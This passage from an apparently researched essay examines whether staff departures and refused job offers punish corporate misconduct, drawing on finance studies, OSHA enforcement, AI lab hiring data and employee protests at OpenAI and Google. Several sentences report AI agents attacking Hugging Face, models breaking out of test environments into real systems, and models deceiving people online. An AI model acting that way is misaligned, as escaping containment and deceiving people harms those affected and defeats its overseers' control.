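Former employees can also lose pay for misconduct that began after they left. Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim (2017), in *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?*, used an executive search firm's records of 2,034 executives who changed jobs. Some had left a company before it committed financial misconduct, and nobody had legally implicated them in it. About 18 per cent of the sample had worked for such a company, according to Gaskell's *The Impact Scandal Has On Your Career*.

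These executives received about 4 per cent less in cash pay when they moved, or roughly $12,000 a year, after adjusting for their previous pay and the kind of job. The estimate varies somewhat with the method. Radical Compliance's *The Salary Penalty for Misconduct* (2018) gives 4.6 per cent overall and 9.9 per cent for executives in finance jobs, where a new employer has most reason to worry about false accounts.

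A new employer may pay less even when it knows the candidate is innocent. Groysberg and colleagues point out that a company that pays for a background check keeps the result to itself. If the check clears the candidate, the company knows that its rivals haven't paid for one and may be wary of her, so it can hire her for less than she is worth. The new employer then keeps the 4 per cent, and the firm that committed the misconduct pays nothing.

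Stigma can help firms with bad records to recruit. In *Scandal, Associative Stigma, and Sorting in Labor Markets*, Kim, Byun and Raffiee (2025) used administrative employment records to study people whose managers had been involved in scandals. They found that these subordinates tended to move to organisations that also had a history of managerial misconduct. Professional misconduct, such as taking bribes, damaged subordinates' careers more than personal misconduct, such as an affair, and drove more of them out of the industry. The tendency to move to organisations with a history of misconduct was stronger after personal misconduct, partly because more of those subordinates were still in the industry.

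Kim and colleagues also ran experiments in which they described imaginary candidates and employers to participants. The results suggest that subordinates fear rejection elsewhere, and that organisations with a record of misconduct are more tolerant of them. They found less evidence that either side liked misconduct.

This seems to conflict with DesJardine and Briscoe's finding that people who left penalised firms favoured cleaner ones. But DesJardine and Briscoe studied everyone who left large companies, most of whom probably had no personal tie to the offence, while Kim and colleagues studied people who had worked for the offender. Both findings could be right if people with little stigma go to clean firms and people with a lot of it go wherever they can get hired. A firm with a bad record would then lose some staff after its own scandal and gain others after scandals at other firms.

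Even people directly involved in misconduct sometimes suffer no stigma. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and often misreported the quality of the loans. *Do labor markets discipline?* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) compared senior bankers who did this work with similar colleagues at the same banks. The two groups kept their jobs, won promotion and found outside jobs at similar rates. The same was true of the bankers who signed the deals with the most misreporting and the heaviest losses.

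Griffin and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that senior management had implicitly approved of the business. Because they compared colleagues at the same bank, they could not detect any stigma that everyone there shared. Still, the finding that signing a bad deal made no difference is striking. Most large banks were in the same trade, and an employer is unlikely to reject a candidate for doing what its own staff did. If AI researchers think all the leading developers cut the same corners, they may have just as little to fear from having worked at one of them.

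*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru) finds that about half of American financial advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs, but other firms hire many of them. Roughly a third of advisers with a record are repeat offenders. *External Punishment in Finance* (Hamdi, Kalda and Pal) finds that some finance firms seem to pay more for people with traits associated with a record of misconduct.

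Lower-ranked staff may sometimes gain from a scandal. *The Unequal Career Consequences of Misconduct Disclosure*, a study presented in August 2026, followed workers through Brazil's campaign against corruption. Upper white-collar workers at exposed firms took significant pay cuts and were more likely to leave formal employment, but blue-collar workers who kept or regained formal jobs received large and lasting pay rises. The study attributes this to exposure breaking up unfair pay arrangements inside the firms.

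This is nearly the reverse of the American result, in which lower-paid workers lost the most. The offences differed, and a firm that wins contracts through bribery doesn't need to hire surplus staff to look successful. The Brazilian gains also exclude blue-collar workers who never returned to formal work, and counting them might show that blue-collar workers lost out as a group.

### Leaving early or keeping quiet

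Stigma raises the pay a firm needs to attract newcomers but lowers the pay it needs to keep existing staff. Suppose two engineers could each earn $90,000 a year elsewhere before a firm's misconduct was exposed, and each would now want an extra $3,000 to overcome her moral objections to working there. One is considering an offer from the firm. Joining would cut her later earnings by the equivalent of $3,600 a year, so she would accept no less than $96,600. The other has worked there for years, so the firm's name is already on her CV. Stigma has lowered her outside offers by 4 per cent, to $86,400, so she would stay for $89,400, which is less than the $90,000 the firm had to pay her before the scandal.

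This could help explain why people who stayed at the fraudulent firms received no premium while some newcomers did. Henley Business School's *Getting paid when the books are cooked* reports that new chief executives at firms caught in financial misconduct tend to receive significantly higher pay. But a chief executive who takes over after a fraud has a harder and riskier job, and may want more money for that reason alone.

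Employees who learn of misconduct before the public does can partly protect themselves by leaving early. In the 2019 draft, people who left in the first year of a fraud earned less at first, but their wages later recovered. The wages of those who left afterwards had still not recovered six years after the fraud ended. However, the early leavers still earned less after the fraud came out than people who changed jobs at honest firms. Choi and Gipper see this as possible evidence of stigma, but the early leavers had sometimes already earned less before the public knew, so they may just have found worse jobs.

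Stigma also gives employees a reason to keep quiet. Suppose an engineer earns $100,000 a year, and exposure of her employer's misconduct would cost her 4 per cent of her pay for ten years, or $40,000. If there is a one in four chance that the misconduct will come out anyway, silence has an expected cost of $10,000. If she reports it, she loses the full $40,000. Reporting therefore costs her $30,000 more on average than silence, even if nobody retaliates. She might avoid the stigma by becoming known as the person who spoke up, but some employers are wary of such people.

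The same calculation applies after an employee leaves. The executives in Groysberg and colleagues' study lost pay over misconduct at companies where they no longer worked, so a former employee who knows about a fraud can still benefit if it stays secret.

Firms can strengthen this incentive. Choi and Gipper cite work by Call and colleagues, who found that companies grant ordinary employees more share options while falsifying accounts, which could discourage whistleblowing. Confidentiality agreements are also common. According to *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, about 57 per cent of American employees in 2017 were definitely or probably subject to one, and 88 per cent of firms used them for at least some staff.

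A larger talent sanction can therefore deter less. In the battery maker's case, the firm would gain $50 million from the fraud and lose $213 million in total if exposed. If fear of stigma made recruits and staff more reluctant and raised the cost of exposure by $10 million, to $223 million, the fraud would still pay whenever the chance of exposure was below about 22 per cent. The chance was originally 25 per cent, and it could fall below 22 per cent if a few more engineers stayed silent.

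### Higher pay and better publicity

Managers who notice that recruitment has become harder can offer more money, improve the firm's image or change what it does, and only the last of these ends the misconduct.

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, collapsed after Enron's fraud. Its other clients then corrected more of their accounts, and those clients' employees demanded higher wages, according to Stanford GSB. The employees feared for their jobs, so the higher wages compensated them for risk, not for misconduct. Bai and colleagues found, in a working paper cited by Choi and Gipper, that firms with poorer financial disclosure pay their employees more. Some firms evidently continue to pay higher wages rather than disclose more.

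Publicity is harder to separate from conduct, because many measures of a company's behaviour rely partly on what it publishes about itself. Dube and Zhu (2021) compared companies that had received their first Glassdoor reviews with companies that hadn't yet. After the reviews, companies' ratings for employee relations and diversity improved, mainly at labour-intensive companies whose first reviews were bad. They also published more about their workplaces.

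Among the more than 2,700 companies in the study, workplace practices improved most where companies competed for talented staff, while disclosures increased most where companies faced pressure from investors, according to Fordham's Gabelli School of Business. This is some of the better evidence that competition for workers changes firms' conduct as well as their disclosures. But Dube and Zhu measured practices with social responsibility scores, and a company may raise its score by publishing more about its good works without treating anyone better.

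### When employers change their conduct

The most convincing evidence that employers change their conduct comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff, usually $40,000. Two workplaces fined $39,000 and $41,000 are probably much alike, but the second was far more likely to appear in the local newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares such workplaces to separate the effect of publicity from that of being a dangerous employer.

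In the 2017 draft, Johnson found that a press release about one workplace led to 1.7 fewer violations at others in the same industry within 5 kilometres, a drop of 73 per cent. Inspections prompted by serious accidents fell by 47 per cent over three years, so these workplaces had probably become safer and not just better at passing inspections. In the published version, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

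OSHA had not named these neighbours. They improved before any scandal of their own, which makes this a rare direct observation of deterrence.

Managers at the neighbouring workplaces may have feared OSHA more than they feared their own workers' reactions, since a press release also reminds employers of inspections. Johnson found two reasons to doubt this. The neighbours did not focus their improvements on the violations described in the press release, as they would have if they expected a crackdown on those. Publicised workplaces also improved more than workplaces that received nearly identical fines without publicity, although both groups already knew about OSHA's enforcement.

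The evidence that managers feared their workers comes from comparing places with strong and weak unions. Where unions were relatively strong, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at nearby workplaces, whether or not those workplaces had a union. Where unions were weak, it made no detectable difference. The 3.9 looks too large, because the overall result implies an average of only about 2.3 violations without a press release, though areas with strong unions may have started with more. These areas may also differ in other ways, such as having better newspapers, and Johnson reported in slides from 2022 that the effects were larger where local newspapers were healthy.

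Johnson did not observe anyone refusing a job, resigning or asking for more pay. Workers' ability to bargain together, which is closer to voice than to exit, apparently made the difference. The misconduct also endangered the workers, so even an entirely selfish employee had a reason to object.

The same is true of wage theft, in which employers withhold pay or breaks they legally owe workers. *Employee Online Reviews and Corporate Wage Theft* uses 3.2 million Glassdoor reviews from 2008 to 2021 and reports that wage theft declined significantly at firms after employees complained of it. The decline was larger where managers faced less personal liability for it, which suggests that reviews can partly make up for weak legal penalties. But employees probably complain most when wage theft is at its worst, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Managers may also have feared that the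 reviews would attract lawyers or regulators.

Firms with more complaints about wage theft also misreported their finances more. The study warns that managers may have replaced one form of misconduct with another. Employees notice when their pay is short, but most can't check the accounts, so pressure from employees could push managers towards fraud that staff are less likely to see.

The evidence that losing staff or applicants changes a firm's conduct is therefore thin. None of these studies documents a firm changing its conduct after that conduct led to a wave of resignations or refused offers. The clearest improvements, in safety, pay and working conditions, all concern how employers treat their own staff. There is much less reason to expect a firm to stop harming customers, investors or the public because its engineers are leaving.

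Comparisons between industries provide a little evidence about harm to outsiders. Choi and Gipper cite a working paper in which Hass and colleagues found that firms manipulate their earnings less, and correct their accounts less often, in industries where workers change jobs more. Managers there may behave better because their staff could easily leave. But these industries differ from others in many other ways, and fewer corrections could also mean that fewer people stay long enough to discover problems.

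Job mobility can also encourage misconduct by employees. Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk*, measured bankers' opportunities by hiring at other institutions where their former colleagues worked. When opportunities improved, banks lent more to risky borrowers. Bankers were normally more likely to lose or leave their jobs after their borrowers got into trouble, but a typical improvement in opportunities (one standard deviation) offset more than 80 per cent of this penalty. They also found a similar pattern among 140,000 financial advisers, who committed more misconduct and suffered less for it when they had better prospects elsewhere.

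Whether staff who can easily change jobs restrain a firm therefore depends partly on who wants the misconduct. If managers order engineers to alter test results, engineers with other job offers can more easily refuse. If the engineers themselves want to skip the tests, to finish sooner or earn a bonus, they have less to fear from being caught when they have other offers.

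## Whether AI researchers move because of safety conduct

Data companies count AI researchers' moves using public information such as LinkedIn profiles. One of them, Zeki Data in Britain, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 12 such people joined Google DeepMind for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two did in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's ratios of arrivals to departures for 2025 were 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

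The lab that talks most about safety has the highest ratio, as one would expect if researchers preferred careful employers. But DeepMind's latest figure comes from a different year than the others, and Zeki compiled its data in August, before the third quarter ended. DeepMind's starting figure of 12 may also be too high. Google merged its Google Brain research group into DeepMind in April 2023, and Zeki may have counted the transferred staff as arrivals.

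### How growth and size distort the figures

A growing lab has a high ratio even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's. If a lab with 1,000 researchers loses 100 in a year and still grows by 270, it must have hired 370, or 3.7 for each one who left. In general,

arrivals per departure = 1 + g/q

where g is the lab's yearly growth and q is the share of its staff who leave in a year. Zeki also estimated how fast each lab's research and engineering staff have grown since 2022. The third column of the table shows what the ratios would be if exactly 10 per cent of staff left every lab each year.

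| Lab | Average yearly growth | Arrivals per departure if 10 per cent leave | Zeki's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27 per cent | 3.7 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 97 per cent | 10.7 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Anthropic | 152 per cent | 16.2 | 22 (2025) |

Growth alone would give Anthropic more than four times DeepMind's ratio, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Zeki's ratios imply that about 7 per cent of Anthropic's researchers and 21 per cent of OpenAI's left in 2025, though these estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years. Anthropic's staff were also newer. At 152 per cent growth, at least 60 per cent of the people there at the end of a year arrived during it, and few people leave a job that quickly.

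Nolan also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, because 19.2 per cent of leavers but 15.6 per cent of joiners specialised in them. This is a loss in share, not in number, because DeepMind had two arrivals for each departure. For every 100 leavers, about 19 of them specialists, there would be 200 joiners, about 31 of them specialists.

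The most quoted figures on moves between labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and uses its reports to promote its own data platform. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire doesn't mention adjusting for the size of the labs in its note on methods. If it only compared the number of people moving each way, size could account for much of the difference.

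Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 engineers and Anthropic has 500, and a tenth of each group leave every year. Anthropic has more vacancies for its size, so it hires 20 per cent of the engineers who leave OpenAI, while OpenAI hires 10 per cent of those who leave Anthropic. Forty engineers then move from OpenAI to Anthropic each year and five move the other way, a ratio of eight to one, even though no engineer in the example cares about either lab's conduct.

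Retention is a better measure because it doesn't depend on a lab's size. SignalFire found that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. The recruits had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If people left at a steady rate, about 11 per cent of Anthropic's recruits and 18 per cent of OpenAI's left each year. Zeki's figures imply a similar gap, so Anthropic probably kept a larger share of its staff than OpenAI did.

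But DeepMind kept its staff almost as well as Anthropic did, even though 11 engineers apparently left DeepMind for Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. This imbalance therefore can't mean that DeepMind's staff were unusually eager to leave. SignalFire expected some of it, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving workforce. It attributed Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible work and the popularity of its product among developers, and didn't list safety as a reason.

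The two companies' figures also conflict. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were each hiring engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them. That matches Zeki's ratio for Meta but is far below its ratio of 22 for Anthropic. SignalFire counted ordinary software engineers while Zeki concentrated on research and advanced engineering, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a gap this wide is a reason to distrust small changes in either series.

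### Why researchers left DeepMind

The people who left DeepMind had many reasons unrelated to safety. Three current and two former employees told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, falling morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of rivals' unlisted shares. Fortune (2026) likewise treated the June departures of Noam Shazeer and of John Jumper, a Nobel laureate for his work on DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, as a bad sign for DeepMind in that race.

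Safety also does not easily explain where they went. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent joined Anthropic, but 21 per cent joined Meta, which does little to present itself as the careful lab, and 14 per cent joined OpenAI. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering recruits fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer that makes no comparable appeal to safety, gained the most.

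A focus on products is a better-supported explanation. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper have left, and the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the 29 within a year, many of them to its commercial Gemini models. Jumper's move to Anthropic only partly fits this explanation, because Anthropic also sells a commercial model.

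Limits on publishing are harder to separate from conduct. In 2025 DeepMind introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. A researcher who leaves because she can't publish a training method is protecting her career, but one who leaves because DeepMind blocked her paper on a weakness in its product may be objecting to misconduct. Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive, but a count of departures doesn't show which kind of paper the people who left had wanted to publish.

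In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's highest offers because he thought it unfair to equally talented staff whom Meta had not approached. According to OODA Loop, he said that employees were staying anyway. This is evidence that researchers do not simply take the largest cash offer, but it is weaker evidence that they stayed for the mission, because Anthropic's shares were rising and might have been worth more to them than Meta's money.

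OpenAI also continued to attract prominent people after the Hugging Face breach. Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI until she left in November 2024, and she later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026 she announced that she was leaving the start-up because being a founder was damaging her health. Axios, citing The Information, reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Some of OpenAI's critics fear this work most. Weng may have agreed to the move before the breach became public, and she may believe she can make the work safer. Still, she knew OpenAI's safety practices from the inside and was reportedly willing to return.

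### Researchers who said safety was the reason

Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, are the clearest example of people leaving one lab over safety and strengthening a rival. Their departure did not stop OpenAI from hiring new safety researchers or from releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two years after Anthropic's founding. One of these researchers was Jan Leike, who became OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

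Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever also left in May, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic and continued the same kind of research there.

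Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until earlier that year, told Fortune (2024) that the company was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, but was not ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AI risk, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. He estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months.

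SignalFire's retention figures imply an annual loss of 18 per cent, or five or six people from a group of 30. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that about 14 left in less than a year. This gap is better evidence of a safety motive than any comparison between labs, because the safety researchers and their colleagues had the same employer, the same kind of shares and the same access to leading models. But it rests on one critic's estimate, and he could not speak for everyone who left. Some may have gone because OpenAI had broken up their teams.

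The departures continued in the autumn of 2024. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned after more than six years, saying that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for it. OpenAI also disbanded his team, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, left soon afterwards, evidently in part because of earlier resignations. In Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*, she mentions the changes at the company and "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture".

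OpenAI didn't need to pay to replace many of these people, because it no longer wanted their teams. Losing them wouldn't necessarily delay the next model either, since most of them worked on controlling and preparing for advanced AI rather than on training it. So the staff most likely to leave over safety may be the ones whose departure harms a careless lab least.

Two well-known resignations in February 2026 show that researchers' objections vary. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising, which she feared could lead ChatGPT to manipulate its users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Better security around model tests would not have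 addressed her objection, which was to a business decision.

Two of the most prominent people to resign after the July breach left Anthropic rather than OpenAI. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Jacob Coxon left in September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

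Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and incidents in which Anthropic's models deceived people online. He thinks Anthropic avoided anything as severe partly through luck, and insists that the problem is not one particular company. OpenAI's failure thus contributed to an employee leaving its rival. OpenAI's managers have no reason to fear such departures, which Anthropic's managers can't prevent by running their own company well.

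Counts of moves between labs also miss people like Benton, who left for METR. A researcher who objects to every lab may leave them all. Her departure would count in Zeki's total for her old lab but not in SignalFire's comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic. The researchers with the strongest objections could therefore be missing from the best-known evidence on whether safety matters. At METR, Benton may still put pressure on labs by making it harder for them to hide their failures.

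David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is the most directly connected to the breach. He had previously led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and his safety reports covered 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His complaint went well beyond one failed test, as he wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough backup systems that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes or reactors safe.

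Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture. According to Bot Mutiny, he decided that he and his colleagues had been too busy "sprinting" to consider large changes, let alone make them. He concluded that much of the incentive for safety would have to come from outside the company, which suggests that the fear of losing employees like him may not be enough.

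Robinson's work continued after he resigned. OpenAI published a safety report on its GPT-6.2 models in November. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the report alongside new outside evaluators who work partly within the company. It is too early to tell whether the reports have become less candid. OpenAI had also promised tighter security and better monitoring, but it was under pressure from the breach itself, so Robinson's resignation may have had nothing to do with those promises.

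### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

LinkedIn profiles do not show the jobs people turned down, so refusals are even harder to count than departures. The best-known figures from a technology company concern Facebook. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In May 2019 CNBC, citing former Facebook recruiters, reported that the share of new graduates of leading universities who accepted the company's offers had fallen from about 85 per cent in the 2017–18 academic year to between 35 and 55 per cent by December 2018. Facebook said the figures were wrong.

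A fall in the acceptance rate from 85 to 45 per cent would raise the number of offers a firm needs to fill 100 posts from about 118 to about 222. But the two acceptance rates may not be comparable, because the earlier one covers a whole academic year while the later one stops in December, when some students were probably still deciding. Facebook's share price had also fallen by about two fifths since July, which made any offer that included shares less attractive. Even if the recruiters were right, Facebook could apparently make more offers and keep growing, since its workforce rose by 36 per cent in the year to March 2019.

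Equivalent figures for AI labs are scarce. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reported that candidates accepted 88 per cent of Anthropic's offers for technical jobs and 95 per cent for sales and similar roles. That was a year before OpenAI and Anthropic admitted, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. A fall in both companies' acceptance rates since then would suggest that the incidents put candidates off. If only OpenAI's rate had fallen, candidates might be distinguishing between the two labs' records.

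### What has happened since July 2026

OpenAI's total arrivals and departures since the breach don't seem to be public. Keenable's *DeepMind bled in June, OpenAI in August* (2026), a machine-compiled count of press reports, lists 20 direct moves between eight labs from January to 1 September 2026. OpenAI's losses in the month after the breach are consistent with a talent sanction, but they are weak evidence of a sanction because DeepMind lost five people in June without any comparable scandal. Journalists also report mainly on famous researchers, who receive the most job offers whether or not there is a scandal.

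*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports an OpenAI investor's view that AI companies' chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. It gives no figures on departures. If managers share this belief, it could influence them even if few researchers would really leave, though the belief could fade quickly if the departures never come.

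### How to isolate a safety effect

An event study compares behaviour just before and just after a sudden piece of news. For the Hugging Face breach, a researcher could measure the share of OpenAI's technical staff who resigned each month, and subtract the change at similar companies over the same period:

effect = (O₁ − O₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

The effect of the breach on resignations is the change in OpenAI's monthly resignation rate after the breach became public, minus the change at the comparison companies over the same period. If OpenAI's rate rose from 1.5 to 2 per cent while the others' rose from 1.5 to 1.7 per cent, the effect would be 0.3 percentage points, or six extra resignations a month in a staff of 2,000.

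The subtraction removes changes that affect every company, such as a general rise in pay. It works only if the comparison companies had no shock of their own, and the obvious candidates all did. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents about a week after OpenAI. DeepMind lost Jeff Dean in August, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control the same afternoon. A better comparison group might combine AI researchers at Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, who can also get offers from the leading labs.

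The study would have to stop before 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading and the value of working there, or of leaving, changed for reasons unrelated to safety. It should leave out dismissals, including those of three OpenAI safety staff in October. It should also record the date each person resigned, because people often update their LinkedIn profiles late and a non-compete can delay the next job by months. Some OpenAI staff knew about warning signs in May, so the study should also check for early resignations in June.

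Even a well-designed study of this kind would probably miss a modest effect. At a turnover rate of 1.5 per cent a month, a staff of 2,000 loses about 120 people in four months. Chance would often move that total by 11 in either direction (√120 ≈ 11), so the breach would have to cause roughly 22 extra resignations at OpenAI, a rise of 18 per cent, before its effect could be distinguished from chance. DesJardine and Briscoe estimated a rise of about 4 per cent after large penalties at ordinary firms, which here would be about five people. Detecting a rise that small would take data on about 2,500 normal departures, or more than 20 incidents like this one.

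The study could be more precise if it looked at who left and where they went. If safety drove the departures, they should rise most among people who worked close to the breach or had joined for the mission, and the leavers should favour independent evaluators and labs with better records. Slow hiring would be another sign of trouble, and repeated snapshots of job advertisements could show whether technical posts at an exposed lab stay open longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has analysed the labs' advertisements by role and region.

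Job offers would be a better test than resignations. Some candidates must have held offers from both OpenAI and another lab when the breach became public. Their pay offers were already fixed, so the news was the main thing that changed. Suppose that before the breach, half of these candidates chose OpenAI when both offers paid the same, and that afterwards half chose it only when it paid $200,000 a year more. That $200,000 would measure how much more the typical candidate now minded OpenAI's record than the other lab's, which is the difference between m and m′ in the earlier model.

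The labs and their recruiters have these records but little reason to publish them. Researchers could instead ask candidates, if they did it soon after the decision and asked for the written offers. A candidate who says a year later that she turned down OpenAI on principle may have forgotten that the other offer paid more.

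## Whether dissent from inside changes what AI developers do

Six of the best-known attempts by employees to change an AI developer from inside had very different results.

| Date | What staff wanted | Who signed | Threat to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Google to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon drone project, and never build technology for war | over 4,000 of about 85,000 | no, but about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out weapons work, then withdrew that rule in 2025 |
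| November 2023 | OpenAI's board to resign and rehire Sam Altman | over 700 of about 770 | yes | Altman returned within five days and still runs the company |
| May 2024 | OpenAI to stop making leavers promise silence | no public petition | no | OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week, apparently for good |
| June 2024 | freedom to warn the public about AI risks | 13 people, 11 of them current or former OpenAI staff | no | no developer accepted every demand, but California later made some of them law |
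| February 2026 | Google and OpenAI to refuse certain military uses of their models | about 900, mostly at Google | no | OpenAI signed a Pentagon agreement, then tightened its wording |
| July 2026 | US government support for ways to pace AI development | at least 1,171, including 394 at OpenAI | no | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours |

One explanation is that staff win when their demand suits management, or when so many credibly threaten to leave that managers can't risk losing them.

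### When managers give way

Project Maven, in which Google's software picked out objects in drone footage, fits neither half of this explanation. Google's managers had wanted the contract, and fewer than 5 per cent of the staff of its parent company, Alphabet, signed the letter against it. But the contract was small, reportedly worth at least $9 million at first. If replacing an engineer costs $100,000, as at the battery maker, Google would have lost that much if 90 people had resigned, or about one in 45 of those who signed. Managers may instead give way when refusing would cost them more than agreeing.

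This version also helps explain why Google later changed its mind. People at the company had reportedly hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, and it would have taken 2,500 resignations to match that. The staff had won a decision about one contract, and the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. Demand for military AI grew, and in February 2025 Google removed the rule against weapons from its principles, less than seven years after the staff had won it.

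The staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 is the clearest case of employees making a credible threat to quit. The board removed Altman on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder, then hired him to run a new AI team. By the following Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter saying they would quit unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, according to a news report that MoneyCentral republished. That night an OpenAI vice-president told anxious employees that talks with Altman, the board and the company's interim chief executive were still unresolved.

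The signatories could have left without losing much. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, so w′ was close to w in the condition for a researcher choosing between two labs, and nobody would have had to leave first or lose her colleagues. The signatories also had money at stake in Altman's return. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and both the sale and the company might have collapsed. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressured to sign and had not wanted to work for Microsoft. But the board couldn't know how many were bluffing, and even if only half of the signatories had left, OpenAI would have lost nearly half its workforce.

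The staff used this threat to restore Sam Altman as chief executive, not to punish a safety lapse. The directors had accused him of a lack of candour but never told staff what he was accused of concealing, so staff had no particular misconduct to judge. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman left the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, later told Fortune that the company was increasingly marginalising people who worked mainly on AGI safety. Other prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that people like Kokotajlo exaggerated the danger, and an employee who agreed with LeCun could have signed in November without feeling they were doing anything wrong.

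Six months later OpenAI's employees won a concession without a petition or a threat to leave. Vox revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Within about a week OpenAI said that it would not take back vested shares, and released most former employees from their promises. OpenAI had much more to lose by refusing than by agreeing, because the terms had threatened every employee's savings and enforcing them after Vox's report would have been deeply embarrassing.

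The agreements had helped to keep misconduct secret, so by dropping them OpenAI made every other kind of talent sanction a little easier. The change seems to have lasted, since former employees now criticise the company openly. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo told US senators that he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely.

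In the "right to warn" letter of June 2024, 13 signatories asked AI companies to drop agreements that ban criticism about risks and to encourage open criticism. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and protection for anyone who went public after those channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI involve no illegal act. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

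The thirteen signatories were too few to threaten a mass exit, and they gave outsiders little to be angry about because their letter described no particular incident, as the title of Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests. Platformer thought OpenAI had invited this kind of dissent more than other technology giants because it began as a non-profit laboratory devoted to building AGI safely. A founding promise gives staff a standard to hold the company to, but it doesn't penalise the company for breaking it.

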